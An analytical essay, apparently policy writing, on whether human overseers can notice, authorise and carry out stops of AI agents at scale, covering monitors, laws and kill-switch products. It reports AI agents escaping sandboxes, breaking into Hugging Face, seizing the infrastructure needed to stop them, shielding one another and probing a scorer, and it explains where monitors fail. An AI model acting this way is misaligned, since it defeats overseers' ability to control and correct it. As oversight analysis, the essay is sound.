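Anthropic's own monitors raise fewer alarms than the imaginary one. An automatic monitor screens every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or just under 700 a day, which about seven people could look into. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That is close to the assumed 0.1%, though a record can cover many actions and some of the flagged agents may really have misbehaved. At five minutes each, reviewing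 the roughly 100,000 records flagged each week would take more than 200 people working full time. Anthropic instead sends them to further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

### How people behave at the approval prompt

Even if a company hired the 300 people, they would probably miss a lot, because attention fades when almost everything turns out to be fine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it. Researchers who study robot teams describe a related "out-of-the-loop" problem, which *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* attributes partly to operators lacking engagement with the task and awareness of its state.

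Anthropic measured something close to this with Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default used to ask the user's permission before each action. In the experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If a tester approved it, the vendor recorded the answer and nothing else happened.

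Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers, but they knew it was a test, which should have made them more careful. Testers who click through prompts without reading may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain some of the decline. And Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. But even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss more than half of them.

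In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they approve without reading, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may disagree with plans more often than with single commands, but a plan is also easier to read carefully because it comes up once, while permission prompts can come by the hundred. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

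Users who approve fewer actions by hand may still be paying attention. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, from February, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

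This is a reasonable reading, and a somewhat encouraging one for the off switch, because these people are on the loop and do interrupt. But their reasons are mostly mundane. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't list catching a dangerous action among the common reasons. A user who steps in because the agent has misunderstood the database is watching its work, but not necessarily watching for harm.

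Most of these users were also watching one agent work for short stretches, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. On Anthropic's service for developers who build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant agents more freedom.

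Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user grows complacent and its rare failures are harder to spot. In the fan-out formula, better agents have a longer neglect time, so one person can supervise more of them. But the formula assumes that the person checks an agent as well on the eightieth uneventful visit as on the first, and the testers' results suggest otherwise.

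### Harm that no single agent shows

A reviewer who read every agent's record one at a time could still miss harms that arise only from the agents' combined actions. Suppose 30,000 agents each send 50 requests a minute to the same online service, and their owners have set an alarm to go off if any one agent sends more than 100. No alarm goes off, because each agent is at half its limit, but the service receives 1.5 million requests a minute and fails if it can handle only a million.

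Agents that manage money could do the same to a market. If each follows the cautious rule of selling when the price has dropped by 5%, together they can turn a dip into a crash. Stock exchanges guard against this by halting trading based on how the price moves, rather than on any one trader's conduct.

Agents that work together can also fail because of how they share information. Passi and Singh describe an agent that doesn't ask for information it needs and another that passes on incomplete information. The agent that receives incomplete information may act sensibly on it, so a reviewer who sees only that agent's side will approve its actions. A single message can look harmless in the same way. The first note on OpenAI's server asked for a missing file, which is hardly alarming until thousands of agents are answering one another.

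Someone therefore has to watch the whole group, but often nobody can see all of it. An operator sees its own agents but not the other operators' agents they deal with. A model provider could in principle see more, because many operators' requests pass through its servers. But Anthropic says that on its service for developers it can analyse actions only in isolation. It can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same stretch of an agent's work, let alone which agents are working together. It also can't always tell whether an action is real, for example whether anyone executes a financial trade that an agent places.

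A provider can stop more agents than any operator can, but it knows less than the operator about what each agent is doing. This weakens the argument that providers are the backstop.

### Whether anyone needs to read everything

A defender of the off switch can accept this arithmetic and reply that oversight doesn't require people to check everything, just as a factory inspector doesn't examine every screw. People can look at samples, watch totals and leave the routine reading to other AI systems. This reply has merit, because sampling and totals make large numbers less of a problem.

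Start with samples. If a fraction $f$ of agents is misbehaving and someone reads the records of $k$ agents at random, the chance of finding at least one case is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of the agents are misbehaving, a random sample of 299 records, one per agent, has a 95% chance of including at least one from a misbehaving agent. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of agents, so overseers could review 299 records whether there were 30,000 agents or 30 million.

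A sample is likely to miss rare trouble. If only one agent in 30,000 is dangerous, a sample of 299 has about a 1% chance of including a dangerous one. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises trouble on sight. A reader who catches it only 13.6% of the time, like Anthropic's testers, would need about 2,200 records instead of 299. Some of the records from July ran to millions of words, so nobody could read one in five minutes.

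Totals reveal small changes more reliably as the number of agents grows. If the number of messages an agent sends each day has a standard deviation as large as its average, nobody could detect a 2% rise in one agent. Averaged over 30,000 independent agents, however, the random variation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{30{,}000}$, or about 173, to 0.6% of the average. A 2% rise across the group would then stand out clearly. An overseer could use totals to catch the overloaded service or the falling market, even though no single agent's behavior looks unusual.

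But a total can hide a single misbehaving agent. One agent that sent 100 times its usual number of messages would raise the total by only a third of one per cent. Agents that run on the same model also aren't fully independent. They may all become busier at once for harmless reasons, so the total can vary more than calculated. And when the total does jump, someone still has to find out why before deciding what to stop.

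AI monitors can fill some of this gap, because they can examine every record and a company can add more of them as it adds agents. In Anthropic's experiment with the testers, the automatic check performed equally well no matter how long the session had lasted. Anthropic also took sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Of the sessions in which users had approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automatic check. Users who choose one mode may do different work from users who choose the other, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

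Agents can also alert people themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps when an agent is unsure what its user wants. It's less clear that it helps when the agent is doing something its user would object to, and none of OpenAI's agents alerted a human in July.

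Machines can do most of the noticing, and at Anthropic they already do. If the 100,000 records flagged each week are one or two in every 1,000, the weekly total is between 50 and 100 million. The 50 that reach people are between one in a million and one in two million. Those people may well make good use of the records, but they see what the monitors pass up to them, so whether they learn of a problem in time depends first on the monitors.

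Monitors miss some dangerous actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it let through. A tired human reading behind the monitor would have added almost nothing. At a similar rate, about three of the 30 dangerous actions a day in the earlier example would go unnoticed. A company might reasonably accept that if the worst outcome were a broken test server, but it isn't obviously acceptable if one of the three could be the start of a break-in.

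Monitors that are copies of one model may also fail together, because they are likely to share the same blind spots. With 300 human reviewers, if one has a blind spot, the other 299 can cover for it. The investigators of the July attack had a mild version of this problem when the model they used to read the transcripts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

A company can't easily find out how many dangerous actions its monitors miss. If they miss three among 30 million actions, someone checking at random would have to read about 19 million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The practical alternative is to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitors catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This measures how well the monitors work, but only against the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant.

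The cost of monitoring also grows with the agents. Google DeepMind has published a plan for monitoring the agents it uses internally, and Tech Policy Press quotes Google's expectation that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". Google can afford such measures, but the owner of 88 agents on a home computer probably has no monitor at all and may first hear of a problem from the people it affects.

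## Who may order a stop, and whether they will

Somebody who notices misbehaving agents still has to decide to stop them, and stopping them costs money and disrupts whatever they were doing. That person may also not be entitled to order a stop. People who argue for the off switch treat this step as easy because they assume anyone who wants to use the switch can.

### Reasons to leave agents running

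*Moltbook shows we won't pull the plug* (Piper, 2026), written in February when the site was about a week old, treats Moltbook as evidence about people as much as about AI. Piper observed that most people neither like nor trust AI, yet owners had reportedly signed up 1.6 million agents. Both can be true because people who dislike agents mostly don't run any, so the people most willing to switch agents off usually have none of their own.

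An owner who does find agents useful has a real reason to hesitate. Let $C$ be the cost of a stop, $H$ the harm it would prevent if the trouble is real, and $p$ the chance that the trouble is real. A stop is worth its cost when

$$pH > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

If stopping its agents costs a company 10 million dollars and could prevent 100 million dollars of harm, the company should stop them once the chance of that harm passes 10%. As agents take over more of the company's work, the cost of a stop rises, so the company will want stronger evidence before acting. Gathering that evidence takes time, and the agents keep working in the meantime.

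Larger numbers of agents needn't change the ratio, because a million agents can do more useful work than a thousand, but also more damage. But the company bears nearly all of $C$ and often only part of $H$. If three quarters of the harm would fall on other people, a company acting in its own interest would wait to order a stop until the chance of real trouble passed 40%.

Competition raises $C$ further, because customers can move to a rival whose agents are still running. Governments face competitive pressure too. Donald Trump has urged American AI companies to keep advancing to stay ahead of China, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

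Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards, according to an AFP report in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*. Liability addresses the missing three quarters, because it makes the company pay for harm to others. It works less well when the harm exceeds what the company could pay, or when nobody can tell whose agents caused it, as happened at first with the Hugging Face break-in.

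Of the harms a stop would do, those that come from dependence on AI may be the hardest to avoid. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that as institutions build AI into their daily work, it will become harder to stop agents by cutting off their computing power, because "all of those other legitimate functions will also grind to a stop". Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, complained in the same report that talk of kill switches makes people worry about machines with a will of their own, when growing dependence is the more concrete risk. That dependence is also a reason not to rely on a kill switch, since the more institutions depend on AI, the more harm using one would do.

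*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) extends the point about dependence to whole economies and governments. It argues that these have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, this reason weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and competitors overtake those who hold back. By the end of such a process, people might still have every off switch but depend on AI too much to use one.

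This argument is about where a trend could lead, and dependence doesn't always prevent a stop. Everyone depends on electricity, yet grid operators cut off whole districts when necessary to save the rest of the network. They can do this because they cut only part of the supply, plan the cuts beforehand, and know they are allowed to make them. A hospital with a backup system can also manage without its main one for a day.

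### The stops of 2026

Some companies did stop costly work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

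Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, it said on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By then its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

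OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and, by 25 September, had announced a pause in training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it first needed to be confident in additional safeguards.

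A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that nobody will ever order a stop. Giving up a planned release puts a company at a disadvantage to its rivals, and OpenAI did it with no reported outside order. It also responded faster than before. The summer shutdown began about 54 days after the agents' message board was first seen, while the broad pause in September came at most five days after one agent's escape. By then, though, Congress and the press were watching OpenAI.

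The pauses are weaker evidence about whether companies would stop agents that customers depend on. They mainly affected training, testing and a model that nobody outside the company was relying on yet, so few customers would have lost a service. In each case the company itself decided to pause, and did so after agents had already gone somewhere they shouldn't. Stopping a product that hospitals and banks use every day would be harder.

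Ending one test run on 27 June would have cost OpenAI very little, yet its on-call staff advised against it, so cost can't fully explain the reluctance to stop agents either. People may leave agents running simply because a stop looks like an overreaction at the time.

### Whether the threat of a stop restrains agents

An off switch might do some good without anyone pressing it, if agents behave better because someone could. Take an agent that cares only about completing its task. Honest work succeeds with probability $h$. Breaking the rules succeeds with probability $b$, unless someone notices and stops the agent first, which happens with probability $d$. The agent does better by behaving when

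$$h > (1-d)\,b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d > 1-\frac{h}{b}.$$

If honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always works when nobody intervenes, a chance of being stopped just above 20% is enough to keep the agent honest. If honest work succeeds only 10% of the time, the chance of being stopped has to exceed 90%. If the task is impossible, only the certainty of being stopped could deter cheating, because an agent that would fail by working honestly loses nothing if it cheats and is stopped.

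Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in this position. The threat of disqualification led them to look for clues about the scorer instead of returning to honest work.

The threat of being stopped can deter an agent only if the agent knows that people might stop it, believes that they would notice its conduct, plans far enough ahead for this to matter, and counts being stopped as a loss. But an agent that minds being stopped very much has a reason to hide its misconduct or interfere with the switch. Overseers would therefore want it to mind just enough to be deterred, which is hard to ensure when they can't inspect its motives well.

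A group of agents is even harder to deter. Some of the July agents sacrificed their own runs for the others, so threatening to stop one of them would have had little effect. Threatening to withdraw the whole model would put more at stake, but each of thousands of agents could reason that its own conduct was unlikely to change the decision.

The threat of a shutdown also has to be believable. If everyone knows that withdrawing a model would paralyse the businesses that use it, an agent with access to the news might well conclude that nobody will withdraw it.

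Training can produce a similar result without a threat. If developers end a training run without reward whenever the agent leaves its permitted environment, the model may learn to stay inside. It doesn't need to weigh the chance of being caught, so this approach doesn't depend on the assumptions about its motives. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for leaving their permitted environment.

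Companies are easier to deter than agents because companies have money to lose and lawyers who read the rules. Governments have aimed most of their proposed laws at companies.

### When the power to stop has no owner

An off switch needs someone with the right to use it. In a talk called *Building an Off Switch for AI*, Gillian Hadfield, who now works on AI and legal systems at Johns Hopkins University, presented the off switch as a problem of governance. She cited a column by Ezra Klein on the events at OpenAI in November 2023. The company's board had used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but staff and investors revolted, and he was back within days. The board was trying to remove a person, not to halt an AI system, but its experience shows that a body with the legal authority to act may not be able to withstand the consequences.

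Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (September 2026) that often no one has even the formal authority to order a stop. About 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents he examined had no usable stop, and he concludes that the missing element was mostly legal.

The 80% figure covers only known incidents, which are bound to include too few successful stops, because when someone halts an agent in time there is often nothing to report. For example, there might be 10,000 cases of trouble, of which 8,000 had a usable stop and 2,000 had none. If all of the 2,000 became known incidents but only one in 16 of the 8,000 did, 80% of the 2,500 known incidents would have had no usable stop. So we can't use the figure to estimate how often people could stop an AI system. It is more useful for describing what was missing when things did go wrong, which may matter more to someone drafting a law.

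Perez's diagnosis only partly fits the July break-in, because OpenAI already had the right to stop its own agents. Hugging Face did not, but a legal right to demand a stop would have been little use until it learned whose agents they were. A duty to report the earlier escapes might have helped more, since Hugging Face could then have asked the right company on the first day.

### What the laws and bills would require

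Most proposals require companies to be able to stop their systems and give someone the power to order a stop. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop a system | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee a "high-risk" system | The same people | In law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
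| California's SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models, before training them | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's recommendations of November 2026 | Developers of large AI systems | The state, in an emergency | Lawmakers have drafted bills |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that sell access to the most expensive models | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | Introduced in July 2026, not law |

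Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the oldest of these that is law. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must design them so that a person can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That authority would have mattered to an on-call engineer wondering whether to end a test run.

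The article is about one system and the people watching it, so it is little help to someone facing thousands of agents from many operators. An agent that does ordinary office work may also not count as high-risk. Companies don't have to comply yet either, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

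#### California

California came close to requiring a kill switch two years before the events of 2026. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have barred developers from training a model until they could promptly carry out a full shutdown. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all publicly criticised the bill. Critics said that it threatened innovation and that some of its requirements were technically infeasible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

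The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, contains much less. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. But CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened. It does not cover a break-in that only exposes data.

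Newsom changed course after the summer's incidents. His executive order of 18 September told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch was feasible and how the state might require one, but did not impose one. According to UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thought the vetoed bill was more specific because it required safeguards before training began.

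The agencies' report went further than the order. It recommends that companies develop verified plans for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could do so only if the danger were imminent and the developer were unable or unwilling to contain it, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

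Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and strongly supports California's plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* what a verified shutdown plan would involve. An independent evaluator would check it, and the company would have to look for ways the shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting or copying itself elsewhere, or outsiders getting hold of the controls. This is a better test than asking whether a switch exists. OpenAI could truthfully have said in July that it had one, but finding the last running version of the model still took ten days.

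The report also recommends giving companies 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report most serious incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin adds that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Without such reports, the state would have little idea when to order a stop.

None of this is law. Newsom wanted the legislature to act before he left office, but *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (KALW, 2026) quotes the legislative expert Chris Micheli as saying this was unlikely. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra takes over as governor. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that Newsom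 planned another executive order as a stopgap, so that agencies could begin preparing for laws that hadn't yet passed. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

Even if lawmakers vote quickly, the law might not take effect soon. Wiblin says that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority, and Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses, but he expects it to be harder to get that many votes for the strongest rules. Wolffe reports that a law passed in a special session would take effect immediately, while Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends.

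#### The federal bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, proposed a federal kill switch two days after OpenAI made the Hugging Face break-in public. U.S. House records list their bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Moran had introduced another bill in June that would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

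The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses dollar thresholds to define which models and companies it covers. A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. A company is covered if it offers such technology to others through a service and received at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year. The department would have to revise both definitions every year, partly based on how companies release their models' files.

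Companies covered by the act would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than five days, so the department could easily receive its first official report of such an attack after it had ended.

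After determining that a serious incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

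A company that defied an order would risk a fine of up to 20 million dollars a day, or 7.3 billion dollars a year. A company earning more than that from a model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for refusing. The fine alone might therefore not make the biggest companies comply, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

The bill counts unintended conduct as an incident if it kills at least ten people or does 100 million dollars of damage. Other kinds of incident require no damage, such as sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Strangely, every kind must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That could exclude the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a structured test.

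A court might decide that the agents had left the test when they left their sandbox. The bill partly supports this reading, because it defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could easily argue that the term covers what the agents did. As written, the bill gives the government broad power over models that customers are using, but perhaps none over the kind of incident that prompted it. California's proposal would fit that incident better, because the state could act on an imminent danger before any harm occurred, provided it knew about the danger.

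### Mistaken and abusive stops

Any official who can stop a dangerous system can also stop a harmless one. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that businesses could lose a service they depend on because of an order to someone else. Under the federal bill, a mistaken order could stand for about a week before the Secretary had to answer the company's request to reconsider.

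The bill requires the department, when it writes its rules, to consider measures milder than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to an earlier version. The department must also consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. The milder measures make acting early less disruptive, which should make officials and companies readier to act. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the harm the stop itself would do.

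The catch in the bill, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. A government could threaten a company it disliked with a shutdown, and the broad definition would make this easier, since almost any large model sometimes does things its developer didn't intend. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but all three serve the same president. Review by Congress and the courts is a more independent check, though it comes after the order.

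AI companies already decide for themselves when to stop their systems, and they don't have to explain why. When members of Congress questioned OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents, it told them on 2 September that it was working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Goryachev, who quotes the letter on his blog, calls this a governance decision as much as an engineering plan, because a private company is setting the conditions for a shutdown. Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had been unwilling to provide the information the members had requested.

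An official might also refuse to use the switch when it is needed. Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax, according to NDTV, and a Secretary who answers to him would probably hesitate to shut down a leading American model. The power works only if its holder is willing to use it, and the law was meant to solve that same problem with companies.

A mandatory switch could also be dangerous if outsiders gained control of it. The most extreme form of this fear is the title of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. A milder version is easy to defend. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one model, a mechanism that can halt it in seconds is an attractive target for criminals and hostile governments. California's plan would at least require companies to test whether outsiders could reach the controls. But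 companies can already cut off their own models, so attackers have a target even without a new law.

Some supporters think a reliable switch would help the industry. One, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers that competitors can't. If that were entirely true, companies would presumably need less pressure to build such switches. Still, a hospital might reasonably prefer a supplier that can switch off one faulty function while the rest keeps running.

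Governments could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring more than one authority to agree to a stop, but they would then miss more emergencies. Suppose three authorities decide independently, and each has a 60% chance of ordering a stop in a real emergency and a 5% chance of ordering one in a false alarm. If any of them can act alone, at least one will order a stop in 93.6% of real emergencies and 14.3% of false alarms. If two have to agree, the figures fall to 64.8% and 0.7%.

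If California's plan and the federal bill both became law, the developer, the state and the Department of Homeland Security could each stop a model without the others' consent. That favours safety over continuity, which seems right if the worst emergencies are far worse than an unnecessary outage. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of this arrangement, because the three wouldn't be fully independent. The state and the department would both get much of their information from the developer, so if the developer missed the trouble, all three would probably fail to act.

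## Reaching every copy of an agent and what it has set in motion

After someone with the authority orders a stop, somebody still has to carry it out. For one agent on a laptop, closing the program is usually enough. Stopping a large group is harder because the agents depend on several things that different people control.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on securing AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It told organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" on their agents immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that an organisation may have to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the servers that run the model, as well as end its process.

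### Where a stop can act

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | Agents it reaches at once | How fast it works | What else it halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The operator | Those on machines the operator can find | Seconds, once found | Often nothing, but sometimes every agent sharing the machine |
| Credentials | The operator and the services that accept them | All that use the revoked credentials | At the next request, or when current access expires | People and programs using the same credentials |
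| Network | The operator or its internet provider | All whose traffic passes through the cut | At the next request | Other traffic on the same route |
| Model servers | The model provider | All that call the model there | At the next call to the model | Other customers, if the provider withdraws the whole model |
| Chips and power | The owner of the machines or the power company | Everything on those machines | At once in one building, far longer across many | All other work on those machines |

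Stops further down the table generally reach more agents but also do more collateral damage. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used stops in a similar order when agents it was testing acted outside the test. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute ended the tests and quarantined the environments they ran in. Later the same day, it disabled access to the models for all users, presumably including some who had nothing to do with the incident.

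Killing the process is the most precise stop, but the operator has to know where every instance is running. In July, OpenAI took ten days to find the last version of its model, even though it owned the machines. A stopped process can also restart. Operators often run long-lived programs under a supervisor, a second program that restarts the first if it crashes, and a supervisor may treat a stop as a crash.

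Revoking credentials leaves the program running but unable to use the services it needs. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, and credentials that expire as soon as practical. If 88 agents log in with their owner's password, revoking it also locks out the owner and can't stop just one agent.

The expiry time matters because many systems give an agent a token, a temporary pass, and don't check the agent again until the token expires. To stop an agent getting new tokens, Okta, which sells identity software, tells administrators to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises the agent. The token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires unless someone revokes that too. If tokens last an hour and the agents are stopped at a random moment, their tokens will have half an hour left on average.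 A thousand agents that each take 1,000 actions a day would take about 21,000 more actions before their tokens expired, compared with about 1,700 if tokens lasted five minutes.

The NCSC also recommends separating the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the model servers from one another where possible. That makes it harder for agents to get control of the machines needed to stop them, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

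### What the commercial kill switches reach

Companies have begun to sell stops of this kind, such as Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft. According to MuleSoft, operators on most platforms can only tear down the runtime, the software environment in which the agents run, which takes several minutes and halts every healthy agent in it. MuleSoft says its product can stop a single request, a session, one agent or an organisation's entire account, and can undo the stop just as easily. The company has an interest in describing the alternatives as crude, but the range of options is useful because operators need less evidence to justify a stop that disrupts little and is easy to undo.

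MuleSoft also says that once someone quarantines an agent, no other route through the system will carry its traffic. But according to its instructions for administrators, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch blocks an agent's access only at model proxies (gateways between agents and models) where an administrator has applied it. Administrators have to apply it to each proxy and register each agent they want to monitor, so the switch doesn't block agents that nobody registered or traffic through a proxy that someone forgot.

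A person also has to review a flagged agent before quarantining it. At five minutes per review, one reviewer would need about 83 hours to check a thousand agents. Stopping the whole account avoids the wait, but it halts the harmless agents too. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes an even broader setting that rejects every tool call through an organisation's gateway from the next request, whether a person or an agent makes it.

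The security company CrowdStrike announced its own AI Kill Switch on 3 November. Two months earlier, SiliconANGLE had reported that CrowdStrike didn't have one, at least in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can now terminate an agent, block it from starting again and cut off its access to the company network. According to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*, chief executive George Kurtz said everyone was building agents but "they never had the off button, and now they do".

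At launch, the switch worked only at CrowdStrike's gateway, which AI traffic has to pass through. A version for the computers where agents run was to follow "soon". CrowdStrike (2026) argues that tools which watch only the network "go blind" when an agent uses a model on its own machine, and this seems to apply to the gateway switch too. A version on the computers themselves could reach such agents. CrowdStrike says its software is on hundreds of millions of devices, but the switch would still reach only devices whose owners had installed it.

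Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, raised a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He called a kill switch a brake and said the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

### A million agents that depend on one provider

The number of agents matters less when they all call a model on one company's servers. The company can stop a million of them with one decision, using the same rule to refuse their requests as it would for a thousand. It doesn't have to find their machines, contact their owners or know what each agent is doing.

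The block also takes effect quickly. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day acts about every 86 seconds. If each action needs a call to the model, half the agents will hit the block within 43 seconds and nearly all of them within a minute and a half. By contrast, stopping the agents on Moltbook through their owners would have required 17,000 separate decisions.

Scale can also force agents to depend on a few companies. If one server can run the model for 50 busy agents, a million agents need 20,000 servers, along with buildings, cooling and a large supply of electricity. An operation that size is hard to hide. On this argument, people should worry less about a million agents than about 50, because 50 could run on a single hidden server.

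This is the strongest reason to think people could still switch agents off when millions are running, and it is largely right for agents that do share a provider. The provider may not know which agents to block, since it often can't tell which requests belong together. It could then withdraw the model from everyone, though this would seriously disrupt its other customers. Whether a government could order the withdrawal is a legal question, but there is no technical obstacle to it.

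Blocking an agent at the model servers prevents it from making new decisions, but work it has already started can continue. If the agent's last action before the block was to start a script that copies files all night, the script will keep copying because it doesn't need the model.

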